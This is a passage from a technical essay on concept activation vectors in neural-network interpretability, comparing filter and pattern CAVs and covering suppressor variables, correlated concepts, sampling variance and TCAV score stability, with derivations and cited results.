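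Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the errors for two features. Only the first contains the signal. The noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c, and the weights of the optimal classifier satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

In the two-neuron layer, the standard deviations are equal and the correlation c is 0.5/0.75, so the ratio of the suppressor's weight to the other neuron's is −2/3. If neuron 1's standard deviation were three times neuron 2's and c were 0.8, the ratio would be −2.4, and the suppressor's weight would be more than twice as large in magnitude as that of the only neuron that detects stripes. The suppressor's entry in the pattern is zero for every c.

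With w₁ = 1, removing the suppressor increases the squared error by c²s₁², and shuffling its values increases the error by twice as much. In the two-neuron layer, removing the suppressor, neuron 2, raises the variance of the score within each group from 0.42 to 0.75, and shuffling it raises the variance to 1.08. The AUC is 0.75 after shuffling, which is worse than the 0.79 after removal, because the shuffled activations no longer cancel any brightness and only add noise. Both tests correctly show that the classifier relies on neuron 2, but they don't show that neuron 2 detects stripes, so the removal test in the table needs the difference of means beside it.

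Later benchmarks extend the idea to non-linear problems. In *XAI-TRIS* (2023), classifiers must distinguish between shapes made of four blocks on noisy backgrounds. Smoothing the noise correlates pixels outside a shape with pixels inside it, which makes the outside pixels suppressors. *EXACT* (2024), which describes a platform for testing explanation methods on such data, reports that methods often highlighted these pixels, which lowered their explanation scores.

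### Whether a suppressor belongs in the explanation

Arguably, a suppressor is not an error, because it provides information about how to read the concept out of the layer. Wilming and colleagues partly agree, saying that suppressors can contain side information, such as how the noise is correlated, that helps a model predict better. In their medical example, a blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A model that knows the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose more accurately, but a doctor who sees a large weight on sex may conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

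In the two-neuron layer, neuron 2 has the same average for striped and plain images, but it helps to tell them apart once neuron 1's activation is known. A neuron 1 activation of exactly 1 can come from stripes at ordinary brightness or from a bright plain image. Among images with that activation, neuron 2 averages 0 on the striped ones and 0.67 on the plain ones. In the derivation by Wilming and colleagues, the suppressor is likewise independent of the label on its own but depends on it once the other feature is known. A filter's weight reflects this conditional relationship, while a pattern's entry reflects how the neuron relates to the label on its own.

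So the disagreement is largely about whether to explain how a stripe detector works, which involves neuron 2, or how stripes change the layer, which does not.

The reply is stronger for neural networks than for brain recordings. A neuron in the next layer also computes a weighted sum of activations, so if it has learned to detect stripes, it may well subtract neuron 2's activation as the optimal filter does. Neuron 2 would then be part of how the network recognises stripes. The fitted classifier can't establish this because it is a separate model the analyst trained on the activations. Its weights show how a later neuron could use neuron 2, but finding out how the network actually uses it requires inspecting the next layer's weights, or changing neuron 2's activation and observing the output.

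### Reading a single weight

A large weight in a filter-CAV does not show that the neuron encodes the concept, and the sign of the weight can also mislead. Suppose stripes raise neuron 1 by 1 and neuron 2 by 0.3. The optimal filter becomes proportional to (0.6, −0.275). Neuron 2 still has a negative weight because it is more useful for cancelling brightness than for detecting stripes. An analyst who relied on the sign would wrongly conclude that stripes lower neuron 2's activation.

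A neuron can encode the concept and still get a weight of zero. With lasso, this can happen when two neurons carry the same information, because lasso may keep only one of them. It can also happen without any penalty. If stripes raise neuron 2 by 2/3, the optimal filter is proportional to (1, 0), so neuron 2 gets no weight, although on its own it would separate striped from plain images with an AUC of 0.71. Neuron 2 would get a positive weight as a detector and a negative weight as a suppressor, and here the two cancel exactly.

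The entries of a pattern-CAV are easier to interpret individually because each one does not depend on the other neurons in the layer. The neuron with the largest entry is not necessarily the best detector of the concept, because the size of an entry depends on the scale of the neuron's activations. Each entry also has a sampling error, which the analyst can estimate from the spread of the neuron's activations within each group.

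The pattern is computed from one layer's activations and doesn't depend on how later layers use them, so even a pattern whose top neurons all respond to timestamps doesn't show that the network uses timestamps in its predictions. Suppose that in the original two-neuron layer the "zebra" output depended only on neuron 2, with a gradient of (0, 1). The pattern for stripes would still be (1, 0), and the sensitivity along it would be zero, because stripes have no effect on this output. The filter (1, −2/3) would give a sensitivity of −0.67, wrongly suggesting that stripes lower the "zebra" output.

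RelMax images also don't show how much a neuron contributes to the prediction, even though relevance takes the network's output into account. RelMax ranks images separately for each neuron, so every neuron with any relevance has top images, however little it contributes overall. A neuron whose top images all show timestamps might account for only a tiny part of the prediction for each image.

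## When concepts occur together in the data

The difference of means cancels other features only if they are unrelated to the concept label, and in real photographs they often aren't. Neckties and beards both occur mostly in pictures of men, so a pattern-CAV for "necktie" also contains some "beard". As *Probing the Probes* notes, pattern-CAVs capture every feature correlated with the target concept.

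### A case where the filter does better

Suppose neuron 1 responds to neckties and neuron 2 to beards. Of 1,000 pictures, 400 show both, 400 show neither, 100 show only a necktie and 100 show only a beard. If each concept is labeled +1 when present and −1 when absent, the two labels have a correlation of 0.6. Each neuron's activation is its concept's label plus independent noise with a variance of 0.25. Adding a necktie to a picture changes only neuron 1, so the necktie direction is (1, 0).

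The pattern is the covariance of each neuron with the necktie label, which is (1, 0.6). It is 31 degrees off, and moving the activations along it adds more than half as much beard as necktie. The least-squares filter is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 0.89 \\ 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is only 9.6 degrees off. Neuron 1 already detects neckties directly, so the beard neuron is useful only as a hint when neuron 1 is noisy, and gets a small weight. Collecting more pictures of the same kind would not improve either vector.

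The smaller angle may not help in a TCAV test. If a class output depends only on beards, its gradient is (0, 1) and its true sensitivity to neckties is zero. Both vectors have a positive second entry, and TCAV uses only the sign of the sensitivity, so both give a score of 1.

### What decides which vector is closer

Let p and q be the directions in which the two concepts change the activations, and let their labels t and t′ have variance 1 and correlation ρ. The part of t′ that we can predict from t is ρt. The remainder, u, is uncorrelated with t and has a variance of 1 − ρ². The activations, measured from their averages, are therefore

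$$a = p\,t + q\,t' + e = (p + \rho q)\,t + q\,u + e$$

where e is noise. The pattern is p + ρq. To get the filter, we multiply the pattern by the inverse covariance matrix of the distractor, qu + e. If every neuron has independent noise of variance σ², the result has the direction

$$p + kq, \qquad k = \frac{\rho\sigma^2 - (1-\rho^2)\,p\cdot q}{\sigma^2 + (1-\rho^2)\lVert q\rVert^2}$$

Both vectors are the concept's direction p plus some multiple of the other concept's direction q. For the pattern, that multiple depends only on how often the two concepts occur together in the data. For the filter, it also depends on the overlap p · q between their directions in the network. The table gives the angle between each vector and p when σ² is 0.25 and p and q have length 1.

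| Correlation of the labels | p and q 90° apart: pattern, filter | 60° apart: pattern, filter | 45° apart: pattern, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0°, 0° | 0°, 23.4° | 0°, 33.7° |
| 0.3 | 16.7°, 3.7° | 12.7°, 18.7° | 9.9°, 27.9° |
| 0.6 | 31.0°, 9.6° | 21.8°, 10.4° | 16.6°, 17.6° |

If ρ is positive and the directions have length 1, the filter is closer exactly when k lies between −ρ/(1 + 2ρ p · q) and ρ. Strongly correlated labels favour the filter, and overlapping directions favour the pattern. If the directions are perpendicular, the filter is closer for any correlation between 0 and 1.

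A ridge penalty λ has the same effect in this formula as raising σ² by λ, which moves the filter towards the pattern. At λ = 1 the necktie filter is 21.6 degrees off. In the earlier brightness example a penalty improved the alignment, so an analyst can't assume that more regularisation gives a better direction. An analyst can calculate ρ from the labels, but p · q is a property of the network, and comparing two ordinary CAVs doesn't measure it.

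### Entangled vectors in a synthetic dataset

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled with a second concept if images containing that concept project higher on the CAV than images without the concept. To study this, they trained a network on each of three versions of Elements. In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, only triangles could be red and every triangle was red, so the two concepts always occurred together.

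The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively similar in the first version and were slightly similar in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar to each other as two CAVs for the same concept. Consistent with this, pictures of triangles had higher projections on the "red" CAV than random pictures did in the second and third versions, but not in the first.

It is not clear how much of this comes from the networks. Nicolson and colleagues drew the examples of "red" from the combinations each version allowed, so in the second and third versions every red object was a triangle. A CAV fitted on such pictures would contain "triangle" even if the network kept colour and shape separate. Fitting CAVs for the same networks on red objects of all shapes would separate the effect of the networks from the effect of the examples. In the third version ρ is 1, which makes k equal to 1,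 so the filter and the pattern both point along p + q and no choice of classifier can separate the two concepts.

The entanglement also affected TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles scored high in the first version, but red also scored high in the second. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score for red misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles and so probably didn't use colour. But a network that treated red as extra evidence for a triangle could also classify them all correctly, because everything red in that version is a triangle. Showing the network red striped squares would be a better test of whether it uses colour.

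CAVs for concepts that exclude each other had negative cosine similarities. The "red" CAV also represented "not green" and "not blue", which Nicolson and colleagues attribute to how the network encodes the colours. The choice of examples could produce the same result. Suppose K equally common colours shift the activations by equal amounts in perpendicular directions. The difference in average activations between red and random pictures then has a cosine similarity of −1/(K − 1) with the same difference for blue, which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues did find weaker negative similarities in the version of Elements with six colours.

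When Nicolson and colleagues used images labelled "absent" as counterexamples in their skin-lesion network, the CAV for regular vascular structures was most similar to the one for irregular vascular structures (0.11), and its similarity to every other concept was zero or negative. This pattern disappeared with random counterexamples. They suspect that the shared counterexamples caused it and conclude that the CAVs don't represent their labels. But the "absent" images have no vascular structures of either kind, so we should expect both CAVs to partly represent "has vascular structures". An analyst who wants the difference between regular and irregular structures should use one as the counterexamples for the other.

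### Pushing the vectors apart

Pahde and colleagues left correlated concepts to future work. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, took up the problem, with Pahde as a co-author. They start from pattern-CAVs and adjust all of them together to minimise

$$L_{\text{pattern}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^{\top} - I\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the regressions that define the patterns. Each row of C is one CAV, scaled to length 1, so CCᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. The second term is the sum of the squared similarities between different CAVs, weighted by α. A variant gives extra weight to chosen pairs.

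They tested this on VGG16 and ResNet18 with two datasets. One was CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities labeled for 40 attributes, such as "mustache" and "wearing necktie". The other was a version of FunnyBirds with 50 classes, in which each type of beak came with a particular type of tail 70% of the time.

Erogullari and colleagues show the overlap in graphs but don't give numbers for it. Before the adjustment, the CelebA attributes formed two blocks, one associated with men and one with women, whose CAVs pointed in similar or opposite directions. After 300 passes over the data, the average absolute similarity between different CAVs was at or near zero in all four combinations of network and dataset.

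Separability fell only slightly on average. In most runs the AUC rose at first, then declined and settled slightly below its starting value. Among individual concepts, the AUC rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". In another experiment, CAVs were fitted from random starting points with values of α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. Values between 10⁻⁴ and 1 gave perpendicular vectors and a higher average AUC than no penalty, while much larger values reduced the AUC sharply.

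Erogullari and colleagues suggest that the AUC rises because fitting the CAVs jointly makes better use of the activation space. A simpler explanation is that the other concept no longer affects the score. In the necktie example, replacing the pattern (1, 0.6) with (1, 0) removes the effect of beards on the score, which raises the AUC from 0.991 to 0.998. Erogullari and colleagues also use the AUC as a proxy for whether a CAV still points in the right direction, but the comparison of filters and patterns showed that it is a poor proxy.

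The tests that put the CAVs to use are more convincing. Erogullari and colleagues added the necktie CAV to the internal code of a diffusion autoencoder, a model that can turn the altered code back into a picture. The original CAV added neckties but also moustaches and glasses, while the adjusted one added mainly the necktie. Those pictures were selected, but a second test measured accuracy. The researchers wrote a timestamp on 40% of the blond faces and 0.5% of the others, and pasted a white box into half of the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. They then trained a network to recognise blond hair and subtracted the timestamp's direction from its activations. With the original CAV, accuracy improved slightly on pictures with timestamps but fell significantly on clean ones. With the adjusted CAV, the network did well on both.

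Removing the correlated features along with the target did harm in this trial, although *Probing the Probes* suggests that pattern-CAVs may suit bias removal precisely because they capture everything correlated with the target. The trial's conditions favoured perpendicular vectors, though, because a timestamp and a white box are separate marks with little in common.

### Whether related concepts should be perpendicular

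Many of the attributes in CelebA are related in meaning. We would expect a vector for "no beard" to point away from the vectors for "goatee" and "sideburns", but the penalty squares the similarity, so it penalizes a value of −1 as much as 1. "Smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" also had similar CAVs, and a smile does lift the cheeks and often opens the mouth. A smile vector perpendicular to the other two might describe some leftover part of smiling that never occurs alone.

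*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) accepts that some overlap may be inherent, as with sentiment and toxicity, because toxic text usually has a negative tone. It also points out that two concepts with overlapping directions can't be changed independently, which is true if we measure each concept by projecting onto its own direction. If we use separate vectors for changing a concept and for reading it, the directions don't have to be perpendicular. For example, if changing the two concepts adds p = (1, 0) and q = (1, 1), we can read the first with the weights (1, −1), which give 1 for p and 0 for q, and the second with (0, 1), which give 0 for p and 1 for q. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses one direction of each kind per concept.

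Whether two vectors are perpendicular also depends on the units of the neurons. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if we multiply the first neuron's activations by 10, they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a similarity of 0.98. As shown earlier, this rescaling need not change what the network computes. Separate directions also don't guarantee separate effects, according to *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025). It tested concepts such as sentiment and tense, and found that steering one feature often changed several concepts.

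A high similarity between two concept vectors may mean that the data can't distinguish the concepts. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.943 between the vectors for warmth and empathy in the language model Qwen3-8B, compared with a median of 0.163 between warmth and all the other concepts. To test whether such similar concepts are distinct, the paper fits each concept's vector twice, on separate halves of the examples. If the two vectors for the same concept are no more similar than the vectors for warmth and empathy, the difference between warmth and empathy may be noise.

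### Balancing the examples or fitting several labels

The most direct remedy is a probe set in which the second concept is equally common in both groups. From the 1,000 pictures in the necktie example, we could keep 100 of each combination, which makes ρ zero and the pattern (1, 0). We could more efficiently keep all the pictures, take the difference of means separately among bearded and beardless faces, and average the two. Matched pairs, where they exist, also balance features that nobody has labelled.

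Regression on several labels does the same job without sorting the pictures. For each neuron we fit

$$a_j \approx p_j\,t + q_j\,t' + b_j$$

so that $p_j$ measures the effect of a necktie with beards held fixed. For two labels with variance 1, the solution is the necktie pattern minus ρ times the beard pattern, divided by 1 − ρ². Here that gives

$$\frac{(1,\,0.6) - 0.6\,(0.6,\,1)}{0.64} = (1,\,0)$$

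This recovers the right direction whatever the angle between the concepts, unlike orthogonalisation. The next table compares the errors at a correlation of 0.6. For the third column, we assume that both patterns turn by equal amounts until they are perpendicular.

| Angle between the true directions | Plain pattern | Patterns made perpendicular | Regression on both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 31.0° | 0° | 0° |
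| 60° | 21.8° | 15.0° | 0° |
| 45° | 16.6° | 22.5° | 0° |

If the labels for two concepts are uncorrelated and the true directions are 60 degrees apart, the plain patterns already match those directions, and making the patterns perpendicular moves each one 15 degrees away from its true direction.

The zeros in the last column hold for a very large probe set. Regression increases the sampling variance caused by the neurons' noise by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1.56 at a correlation of 0.6 but 10.3 at 0.95. Keeping only 100 pictures of each combination increases it by a factor of 2.5. Regression also assumes the effects of the two concepts add up, which matters most when a combination is missing. For instance, only melanomas have timestamps in the altered ISIC2019, so we can't tell from the data whether a timestamp would have the same effect on a harmless mole.

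Both methods correct only for labelled concepts. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that patterns and orthogonality each fix one problem caused by analysing concepts one at a time. Their method, ICON, divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the labelled concepts and the outcome, and reports how much remains unexplained. When two concepts could account for the same variance, ICON assigns it to the stronger one.

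They trained VGG16 on skin images without any added microscope lens, so the network could not have learned to rely on the lens. They then examined it on sets of images in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the total importance in the last two layers. The score based on a linear classifier's accuracy rose with the correlation and reached 12%, about twice what the lens would get if importance were split equally among the 18 concepts and classes. Scores from both filter-CAVs and pattern-CAVs stayed high. In a similar test with a timestamp, the pattern-CAV's share stayed at about 9%, while the filter-CAV's varied between 0.5% and 11%.

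ICON measures importance and doesn't return a direction for steering or removing a concept. Its rule for shared variance can also understate a weaker concept's importance. In simulations by Rane and colleagues, a score based on ordinary multiple regression didn't give irrelevant concepts more importance as their correlation with relevant ones rose. But it needed about 5,000 images to match the accuracy ICON reached with about 250, so regression on many labels is likely to need a large probe set.

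Changing the probe set cannot separate concepts that the network itself has merged. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept Based Models* (2023) found that strong correlations in the training data increase the risk that a model can't tell two concepts apart. If the vectors for "red" and "triangle" still coincide when the probe set contains red squares and blue triangles, the overlap reflects how the network represents the two concepts, and forcing the vectors apart would hide that.

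## How much the vector changes from one sample to the next

Because a CAV depends on which examples the analyst happened to collect, we can treat it as a random vector v and measure how widely it scatters around its average. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, define its variance as the sum of the variances of its entries:

$$\operatorname{Var}(v) = \sum_j \operatorname{var}(v_j)$$

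The variance is zero only if every sample gives the same vector. Doubling a vector's length quadruples its variance, so we should scale vectors to length 1 before comparing methods. The average cosine similarity between the CAVs from two independent samples is then 1 − Var(v). If the variance is 0.2, two analysts who follow the same procedure on independent samples get CAVs with an average similarity of 0.8.

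### The difference of means

With n₊ examples of the concept and n₋ counterexamples, the covariance matrix of the difference of means is

$$\frac{\Sigma_+}{n_+} + \frac{\Sigma_-}{n_-}$$

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices within the two groups. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues derived the mean and covariance of CAVs built from group means and pointed out a close relation to ridge regression. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues generalise that result to the formula above.

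We can now show why FastCAV's vector has the same direction as the difference of means. If a share q of the examples show the concept, the overall mean is q m₊ + (1 − q) m₋. Subtracting it from the concept's mean gives

$$m_+ - \left[q\,m_+ + (1-q)\,m_-\right] = (1-q)(m_+ - m_-)$$

When the two groups are the same size, FastCAV's vector is half the difference of means, so it has a quarter of the variance, but the two vectors are identical once scaled to length 1.

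Labelled concept examples are scarce, but random images are easy to get. Broden, a widely used collection of concept images, has about 50 per concept. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore keep the concept examples fixed and vary only the number N of random counterexamples. The variance of the difference of means is then exactly T/N, where T is the sum of the neurons' variances across random images.

When every run uses the same concept examples, comparing the runs misses part of the error. In the 512-neuron layer described earlier, T is 128 and the concept shifts the activations by a distance of 2. With 50 concept images and 5,000 random ones, the vectors from two runs that share the concept images have a similarity of 0.996. Yet each has a similarity of only about 0.78 to the concept's true direction, because 50 images give an imprecise mean. Refitting with new counterexamples, as Kim and colleagues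 do, cannot reveal this error because every run repeats it. Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of concept examples, and larger sets generally gave vectors that varied less.

### Logistic regression and support vector machines

For logistic regression with an L2 penalty, Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance also falls in proportion to 1/N. The proof has four assumptions:

- Random examples lie on all sides of the concept examples' mean.
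- The constant b falls at the right rate as random examples come to outnumber concept examples.
- The weight vector converges to some fixed vector.
- Extreme activations are sufficiently rare.

The third assumption includes convergence, so the theorem gives the speed of convergence but doesn't prove that it happens. Deriving the variance from the theorem also requires a technical condition that rules out rare, very large errors.

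They tested the prediction on images, census data and film reviews, and on models that combine images with text. For each N between 10 and 300, they trained 50 CAVs on different random examples, repeated this ten times, and fitted the curve a/N + b to the variances. The next table gives values calculated from these curves for one layer of ResNet50 and one layer of a BERT-based film review classifier.

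| Method | ResNet50, N = 10 | ResNet50, N = 300 | BERT, N = 10 | BERT, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Hinge loss (SVM) | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

If the variance were proportional to 1/N, it would fall thirtyfold between N = 10 and N = 300. The variance of the difference of means falls by nearly that much, but that of the SVM, which uses the hinge loss, only roughly halves. Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that all methods approximately follow the 1/N law, which overstates how well the SVM fits it. Their theorems for classifiers describe the limit of very large N, but the layers tested here have more channels than the experiments had random examples. The formula for the difference of means holds at any N.

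Another weakness of the theorem for the hinge loss is that it averages the loss over all examples, so the influence of a fixed set of concept examples shrinks to zero as N grows. In that limit, the classifier can reach a loss of zero by setting every weight to zero and b to −1. It then labels everything "absent", and its weight vector has no direction. Giving the two groups equal total weight in the loss avoids this problem.

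In tests on the census data, a stronger penalty made logistic-regression CAVs vary less, while the random seed for the starting weights made almost no difference. The seed's small effect is expected because the penalised objective has a single minimum, which training should reach from any starting weights if it runs long enough.

### FastCAV compared with SVMs

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with SVMs fitted by stochastic gradient descent. They kept the same 60 images for each concept, drew 30 sets of 60 random images, and computed the average similarity between the resulting vectors. The table shows results for three image classifiers and for a DenseNet-121 that they trained on chest X-rays.

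| Network | Seconds per CAV: FastCAV, SVM | Similarity across draws: FastCAV, SVM | Similarity between the two methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.1, 135.4 | 0.82, 0.40 | 0.84 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.1, 50.5 | 0.79, 0.41 | 0.82 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 6.1, 301.6 | 0.68, 0.22 | 0.84 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.006, 0.44 | 0.79, 0.46 | not reported |

FastCAV reports an average speed-up of 46 times for the general image classifiers. The method is fast because it adds up the activations once, while gradient descent goes through them repeatedly. Both methods were similarly accurate at telling concept images from random ones. On the X-rays, sparse logistic regression took 6.4 seconds per CAV. Its CAVs had a similarity of 0.50 across draws, so the instability isn't specific to SVMs.

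FastCAV's similarity figures are inflated because all 30 vectors use the same 60 concept images. If those images were just another random sample, the vectors would represent no concept, but their average similarity would still be about 0.5 because they would share the chance features of those images. If the concept images were also redrawn for each vector, the average would fall to zero. The SVMs used the same shared images and still scored below 0.5, so the comparison between the methods is still valid.

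Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the SVM's instability partly to gradient descent, which processes the examples in random order and can return different vectors from the same data. The census tests were insensitive to starting weights, but this doesn't contradict their explanation, because the order of examples is a separate source of randomness. An analyst can measure the effect of the seed by refitting on the same examples with several seeds, then vary the examples too and see how much more the vector changes.

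Drawing new random images changed the SVM's vector more than replacing the SVM with FastCAV did, assuming both methods used the same images in the last column, which seems likely. Vectors with a similarity of 0.84 are still about 33 degrees apart. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the agreement between the two methods to the large number of neurons, which makes most examples support vectors, so the SVM takes nearly all of them into account.

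### Martin and Weller on robustness

Elisha and colleagues base their claim that means are more robust than SVMs on *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2019 Cambridge master's dissertation. Some papers credit it to Tyler Martin alone and others to Martin and Adrian Weller. The dissertation proposed the difference of means as a CAV before *PatClArC* arrived at the same vector through regression.

In the four-image example used earlier to explain the maximum-margin vector, the difference of means is more robust only when a support vector moves. The striped images were at (2, 0) and (3, 4), and the plain ones at (0, 0) and (−1, −4). If we move the first striped image, which is a support vector, to (2, 1), the maximum-margin vector turns by 27 degrees and the difference of means by only 3. If we instead move the second striped image to (3, 5), the maximum-margin vector doesn't change, because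 that image isn't a support vector, but the difference of means again turns by 3 degrees.

### Why a steady vector can give an unsteady TCAV score

The TCAV score counts only the sign of each image's sensitivity. Schnoor and colleagues model the sensitivity of one image as normally distributed across samples, with a true value of μ and a variance of σ²/N, where N is now the total number of examples. The chance that it comes out positive is

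$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If μ is 0.1σ, this chance is 84% with 100 examples and 98% with 400. If μ is 0.01σ, 400 examples give only 58%. At μ = 0 it is 50% for every N, so the sign remains a coin toss however steady the vector becomes. Adding zebra images doesn't average out these errors, because all of them share one CAV and their signs can flip together.

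Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as N grew, which they attribute to images with sensitivities at or near zero. Only sensitivities of exactly zero can keep the variance up however large N gets, because the sign of any other sensitivity eventually stops changing. The classifier also seems to cause part of the plateau. In the network that predicts income from census data, the fitted curves level off at a standard deviation of 0.23 to 0.31 for the hinge loss, but at 0.02 to 0.14 for the difference of means.

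### A smooth score

The graded votes that Schnoor and colleagues use instead of signs depend on an image's sensitivity S and its standard error τ, meaning its standard deviation across samples. The new score is the average over all images of

$$\Phi(\kappa\, S/\tau)$$

where κ controls how sharply the score responds to the sign. A very large κ gives back the ordinary TCAV score, and a κ near zero gives 0.5 for everything.

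For the difference of means, we compute τ² by projecting the probe set's activations onto the image's gradient, dividing the variance of the projections in each group by the group's size, and adding the two results. S/τ is then the usual test statistic for comparing two means.

Schnoor and colleagues recommend setting κ to either 1 or 1/√(s − 1). With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and no prior knowledge. Setting κ = 1/√(s − 1) reproduces the average result of Multi-TCAV, which splits the examples into s batches, fits a CAV on each, and averages the s scores.

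The four zebra images from the first TCAV example had sensitivities of 0.4, 1.4, −0.2 and 0.1. Suppose each has a standard error of 0.2, and a new sample changes the last value from 0.1 to −0.1:

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Smooth, κ = 1 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Smooth, κ = 1/2 (matches five batches) | 0.69 | 0.64 |

### Whether to split the examples

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting a fixed number of random examples over several runs to get a stable TCAV score, and using them all in one run to get a stable vector. Averaging the score over s runs divides its variance by about s.

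Schnoor and colleagues advise against splitting in both cases. Each batch has fewer examples, so its CAV is noisier and the expected score moves towards 0.5. Suppose an image's true sensitivity is twice its standard error when we use all the examples. Its expected vote is 0.98 with one CAV, 0.81 with five batches and 0.66 with 25. Some of Multi-TCAV's stability therefore comes from pulling scores towards 0.5. Under the normal model, the smooth score with κ = 1/√(s − 1) needs only one CAV, has the same expected value as Multi-TCAV and never has a larger variance. For an image with zero true sensitivity, its variance is about a third smaller. It is just as biased towards 0.5, though, so κ = 1 is better for judging whether a concept has a positive effect.

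The test used photographs of birds, with ten attributes and ten species. Difference-of-means CAVs were fitted 250 times on samples of 40, 160 or 400 examples. The ordinary TCAV score varied most from sample to sample, and the smooth score with κ = 1/2 varied least. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts.

### More data reduces variance but not bias

A vector can be steady and still point in the wrong direction. The proof by Wenkmann and Garreau shows where the logistic vector ends up. As N grows, it converges to a vector w that satisfies

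$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\,w = \bar a_+ - \frac{E[a\,e^{w\cdot a}]}{E[e^{w\cdot a}]}$$

where n is the number of concept examples, ā₊ is their mean, and E is the average over random examples. The fraction is a weighted mean of the random examples that favours those most similar to the concept. The penalty λ here applies to the total loss, not the average. If the random examples are normally distributed with mean m₋ and covariance Σ₋, the weighted mean is m₋ + Σ₋w, and solving for w gives

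$$w = \left(\Sigma_- + \frac{\lambda}{n} I\right)^{-1}(\bar a_+ - m_-)$$

The limit is a regularised filter, not the difference of means. It is 33.0 degrees from the concept's direction in the two-neuron layer of stripes and brightness, when the random examples are plain images, the concept mean is exact, n = 50 and λ = 1. The different methods don't always converge towards comparable vectors, although Wenkmann and Garreau say that they do.

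The next table compares the pattern with the unpenalised least-squares filter in the same layer. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the vector's angle across samples, and "error" is its root-mean-square angle to the concept. The values are large-sample approximations.

| Images per group | Pattern: spread | Pattern: error | Filter: spread | Filter: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0° | 7.0° | 3.4° | 33.9° |
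| 1,000 | 2.2° | 2.2° | 1.1° | 33.7° |
| 10,000 | 0.7° | 0.7° | 0.3° | 33.7° |

Of the two, the filter varies less from sample to sample here, but its error is much larger. With more images, it varies even less but still points in the wrong direction. In the large layers that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested, the SVM was the less stable method because it had to fit far more weights than it had examples.

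Patterns have their own bias when other features are correlated with the concept, as species are with some attributes in the bird photographs. Schnoor and colleagues compared the scores with a reference that avoids this bias by taking the difference within each species and averaging the results. As the samples grew, the variance of every score fell, but the error of some smooth scores relative to this reference rose slightly.

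## Trials in use: testing a model's sensitivity and removing shortcuts

How much an error in a CAV's direction matters depends on what the vector is used for. Pahde and colleagues tried filters and patterns in two tasks that require a direction to move along: testing whether a prediction depends on a concept, and making a network unlearn a shortcut. The choice of vector decided the outcome in some of these trials and made no difference in others.

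### A concept the model ignores

The first trial is a two-dimensional case in which the correct sensitivity is zero. A linear model with weights (1, −1) separates two classes, A and B. Some points of class A have an artifact that shifts them along (1, 1). This shift changes the model's output by 1 − 1 = 0, so the artifact does not affect the output. Pahde and colleagues fitted CAVs to separate the points of class A with the artifact from those without it, and rotated a distractor relative to the artifact's direction.

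The pattern's sensitivity stayed at zero for every angle of the distractor, while the sensitivity of the SVM's vector rose and fell with the angle. We can estimate the size of the error from the formula for the optimal filter. With a noise variance of 0.25 and a CAV of length 1, the filter's sensitivity has a magnitude of 0.56 when the distractor is at 30 degrees, 0.78 at 45 degrees and 0.93 at 60 degrees. The maximum for any vector of length 1 is 1.41. At 120 degrees the magnitude is again 0.93, but the sign is reversed. An analyst would conclude that the artifact strongly favours class A or strongly counts against it, depending on a distractor that has nothing to do with the model's decision.

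The TCAV score makes this error look even larger. A linear model has the same gradient at every point, so all the sensitivities have the same sign and the score is either 0 or 1. When the true sensitivity is zero, which of the two it is depends on chance, even with the pattern. Pahde and colleagues plotted the sensitivity itself, which shows a tiny error for the pattern and a larger one for the filter.

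The sensitivity along a filter can also be near zero for a concept that the model uses. In the two-neuron layer of stripes and brightness, suppose a class output has the gradient (2, 3). Stripes raise neuron 1 by 1, so they raise the output by 2. But the sensitivity along the optimal filter, (1, −2/3), is 2 − 2 = 0. A sensitivity near zero along a filter is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores a concept. This limitation applies to the finding by Labroo and colleagues that a speech grader hardly used gender, because their CAV was a filter.

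### Concepts the model must use

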